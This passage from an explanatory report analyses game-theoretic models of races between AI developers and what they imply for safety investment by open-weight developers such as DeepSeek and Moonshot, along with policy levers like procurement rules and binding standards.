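*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes ways to make disclosure less risky for developers. They could report some findings only to governments, remove their names from damaging information before sharing it more widely, or commit together to reporting. A joint commitment is useful because companies make it before they know whose results will look bad. But reports that only governments can read wouldn't help a business choose a model.

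### The race to the precipice

Much of the theory about safety and competition comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random level of capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

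Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety.

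With *µ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of *s* = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they both choose full safety.

Information about capability can increase the risk of disaster. In this example, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when the two teams know their own capabilities, and it is also two thirds when they know each other's. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to neglect safety, while one with a comfortable lead can be more careful. On this view, the capability tables that every open-weight developer publishes slightly increase the risk.

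The race model fits open-weight releases only loosely. It describes a single race in which each team makes one decision about safety, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot release a new AI model every few months. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every team as much as anyone else. Teams in the race model still cut safety under that assumption, and a developer that bears little of the harm from misuse has even less reason not to.

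### Can developers cooperate their way out?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accept that competition can push safety below the level companies themselves would prefer, but treat this as a problem companies can solve together.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists five conditions that make a company more willing to invest responsibly: it trusts others to do the same, it gains a lot if everyone does, it loses little if a rival doesn't, it gains little by underinvesting itself, and it loses a lot if everyone underinvests. The penalty *r* in the two-developer game reduces what a company gains by underinvesting. The paper also recommends joint safety research, more outside oversight, and correcting exaggerated beliefs about how much companies' interests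 conflict.

Repeated interaction can also sustain heavy investment. At *b* = 3 with no penalty, suppose the two companies meet again with every new model, and each stays heavy until the other goes light, after which both stay light forever. Staying heavy gives each company 1 per round, while cheating by going light first gives 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation holds if each company values the next round at more than two thirds of the present one. But a company can punish only the cheating it can see, so this arrangement is very hard to sustain when developers don't report their safety work.

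Askell and colleagues treat their analysis as a pessimistic scenario, because being first may not be worth much. Late entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and open-weight developers have done well by following closely behind. Askell and colleagues also argue that drug companies, which value speed too, don't race to the bottom because they face penalties for their failures from regulators, liability law and customers.

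Voluntary schemes have a mixed record in other industries. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and is generally thought to work better. This may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose sanctions. No regulator has comparable powers over the safety commitments that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others signed.

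### What later models add

Several later models let developers copy whichever strategy has been doing well. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers give up some payoff and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones move at a faster speed *s* and risk a setback that hurts only themselves. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) gives two thresholds for the chance of a setback. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe development spreads. Below 1 − 1/*s*, unsafe development spreads and is better for the developers as a group. Between the two thresholds, unsafe development still spreads, although the group would do better if its members were safe. These regions resemble the cases of *b* = 6, 1 and 3.

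If unsafe developers are twice as fast, the dilemma runs from 50% to 83%. If they are 10% faster, it runs from about 9% to 70%. Even a small gain in speed can therefore sustain unsafe development unless setbacks are very likely, and no open-weight language-model developer seems to have suffered a serious one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) presents a related model in which the public can find out about unsafe developers and refuse their products. This is a harsher version of *r*, and it also depends on someone checking whether developers are unsafe.

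Experiments suggest that a player's position in a race also affects how safely they play. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which a player earns 2.4 for an unsafe round against a safe rival and 1.0 for a safe round when both are safe, while the winner of the whole race gets 100. An average race lasts nine rounds, so the prize is far larger than a player's earnings along the way, but each unsafe choice raises the chance of losing everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people reacted to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Open-weight developers may face similar pressure because they are usually behind the best closed models, although people playing for points may not behave like companies with lawyers and investors.

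Some of the newest models of AI races don't assume a single finish line. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms earn profits as they advance, but once capabilities get ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end those profits. If the risk is low, they race and no agreement to hold back can last. Such an agreement is easier to sustain when the risk is higher, safety research progresses faster or the firms are more patient. But the firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities.

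*Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that face a high risk and want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other well, each keeps going, hoping the other will give up first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous. The difference is probably that the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use that knowledge only to beat a rival. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping its side of a bargain.

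### Will light investment last?

Several works cited here support parts of the claim that open-weight developers will always invest lightly in safety, though none defends the whole claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less reason to invest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that postpones a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Both points apply especially strongly to models that outsiders run on their own machines.

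*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The businesses suffer when the model misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the supplier a reason to improve it. But the supplier receives only part of the value its safety work creates for them, so it may invest too little. Competition, however, pushes the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

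Tsoy assumes that the businesses pay a fee, but people who download open weights don't pay one. If the supplier's bargaining power over the fee is set to zero in Tsoy's formula, the supplier does no extra safety training and leaves all of it to its customers. This extension is rough, because Tsoy leaves open-weight models for future work and doesn't cover catastrophic harm, and because DeepSeek and Moonshot do earn fees from their APIs. Still, the result matches the present division of labour rather well, since cloud providers add the filters.

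Developers' own wishes and outside pressure could both bring light investment to an end. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies want a safer industry than competition allows, and people who work at these companies care about what their products do. If so, *b* is higher than a profit calculation suggests. Outside pressure includes the binding standards that Sheehan and Singer expect from China. And if *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is right about risk, racing becomes harder to sustain as models grow more dangerous.

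The events of 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that light safety investment will last. DeepSeek launched V4 and Moonshot launched K3 without publishing jailbreak results, though both had published such results for older models. Capabilities rose sharply in that time, and presumably risk did too, but developers did not respond as the more hopeful view predicts. Risk may not have risen far enough yet, but that explanation would fit almost any length of delay.

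Some developers moved toward greater safety investment. Microsoft began publishing defect rates, Z.ai let outsiders examine GLM-5.3 before it released the weights, and DeepSeek issued its risk policy.

If *b* were as low as 1 for everyone, nobody should have made these moves voluntarily. One explanation is that *b* has risen for Chinese companies that want foreign customers or fear foreign bans. Another is that promising the work costs much less than doing it. DeepSeek had already promised more openness before its thin first report on R1, so the best test of its new policy will be its next model. If DeepSeek publishes dangerous-capability results at launch and Moonshot then does the same, the market probably has two stable outcomes and is moving towards the better one. If DeepSeek publishes them and nobody follows, it is more likely that the companies simply differ.

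### What would shift the balance?

A procurement rule is the most direct way to change the payoffs. A government or a large cloud provider could refuse open models that come without test results for the bare weights. This would penalize every developer that invests lightly in safety, whatever its rivals did, so it is much stronger than a penalty that applies only to a lone light developer. At *b* = 3, a penalty of 2.5 on every light developer makes heavy investment the better choice in all cases, while the penalty of 4 on a lone light developer left both outcomes stable.

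A weak safety rule may be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general system and another that adapts it, and finds that a minimum standard can lower safety if it is below the level they would have reached anyway, but not if it is at or above that level. Tsoy finds no such effect in a model that treats costs and bargaining differently, so the danger is far from certain. A rule should also require developers to run tests, since requiring them only to publish whatever tests they run would reward running none.

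The effect of a capability threshold depends on who sets it. If DeepSeek's V4-Pro counts as a systemic-risk model under the EU's AI Act, DeepSeek must already give European regulators evaluations that it wouldn't have to publish in full. A company can also set its own threshold, as OpenAI did with its High level for biology and cyber. If OpenAI's next open model reached that level, the company would probably not release the weights. The developer that invests most in safety would then leave the open-weight market to rivals that invest less, and the average open model might become less safe.

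If investigators could trace a **serious incident** to one model, its developer would suffer and the others would see the risk of light investment. If they couldn't, the public might blame every open-weight developer. Suppose each company in the two-developer game loses 3 whenever at least one of them is light. At *b* = 3, heavy investment by both becomes stable, because a company that goes light against a heavy rival now gets 0 instead of 3. But two light companies would stay light, since the first to change would pay for safety work and still share the blame for the other. An incident might also lead a government, perhaps China's, to restrict open weights altogether.

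Safeguards that survive fine-tuning would make safety work on open models much more valuable, but mostly to outsiders. A developer would gain only if buyers asked for them or courts began to treat them as a reasonable precaution. Cheap safeguards wouldn't be enough in the dilemma either. At *b* = 3 and *d* = 3, a developer whose safety work cost nothing would only break even, because it would still lose market share to a faster rival. Attacks on existing tamper-resistant models have also shown that the technology is far from ready.
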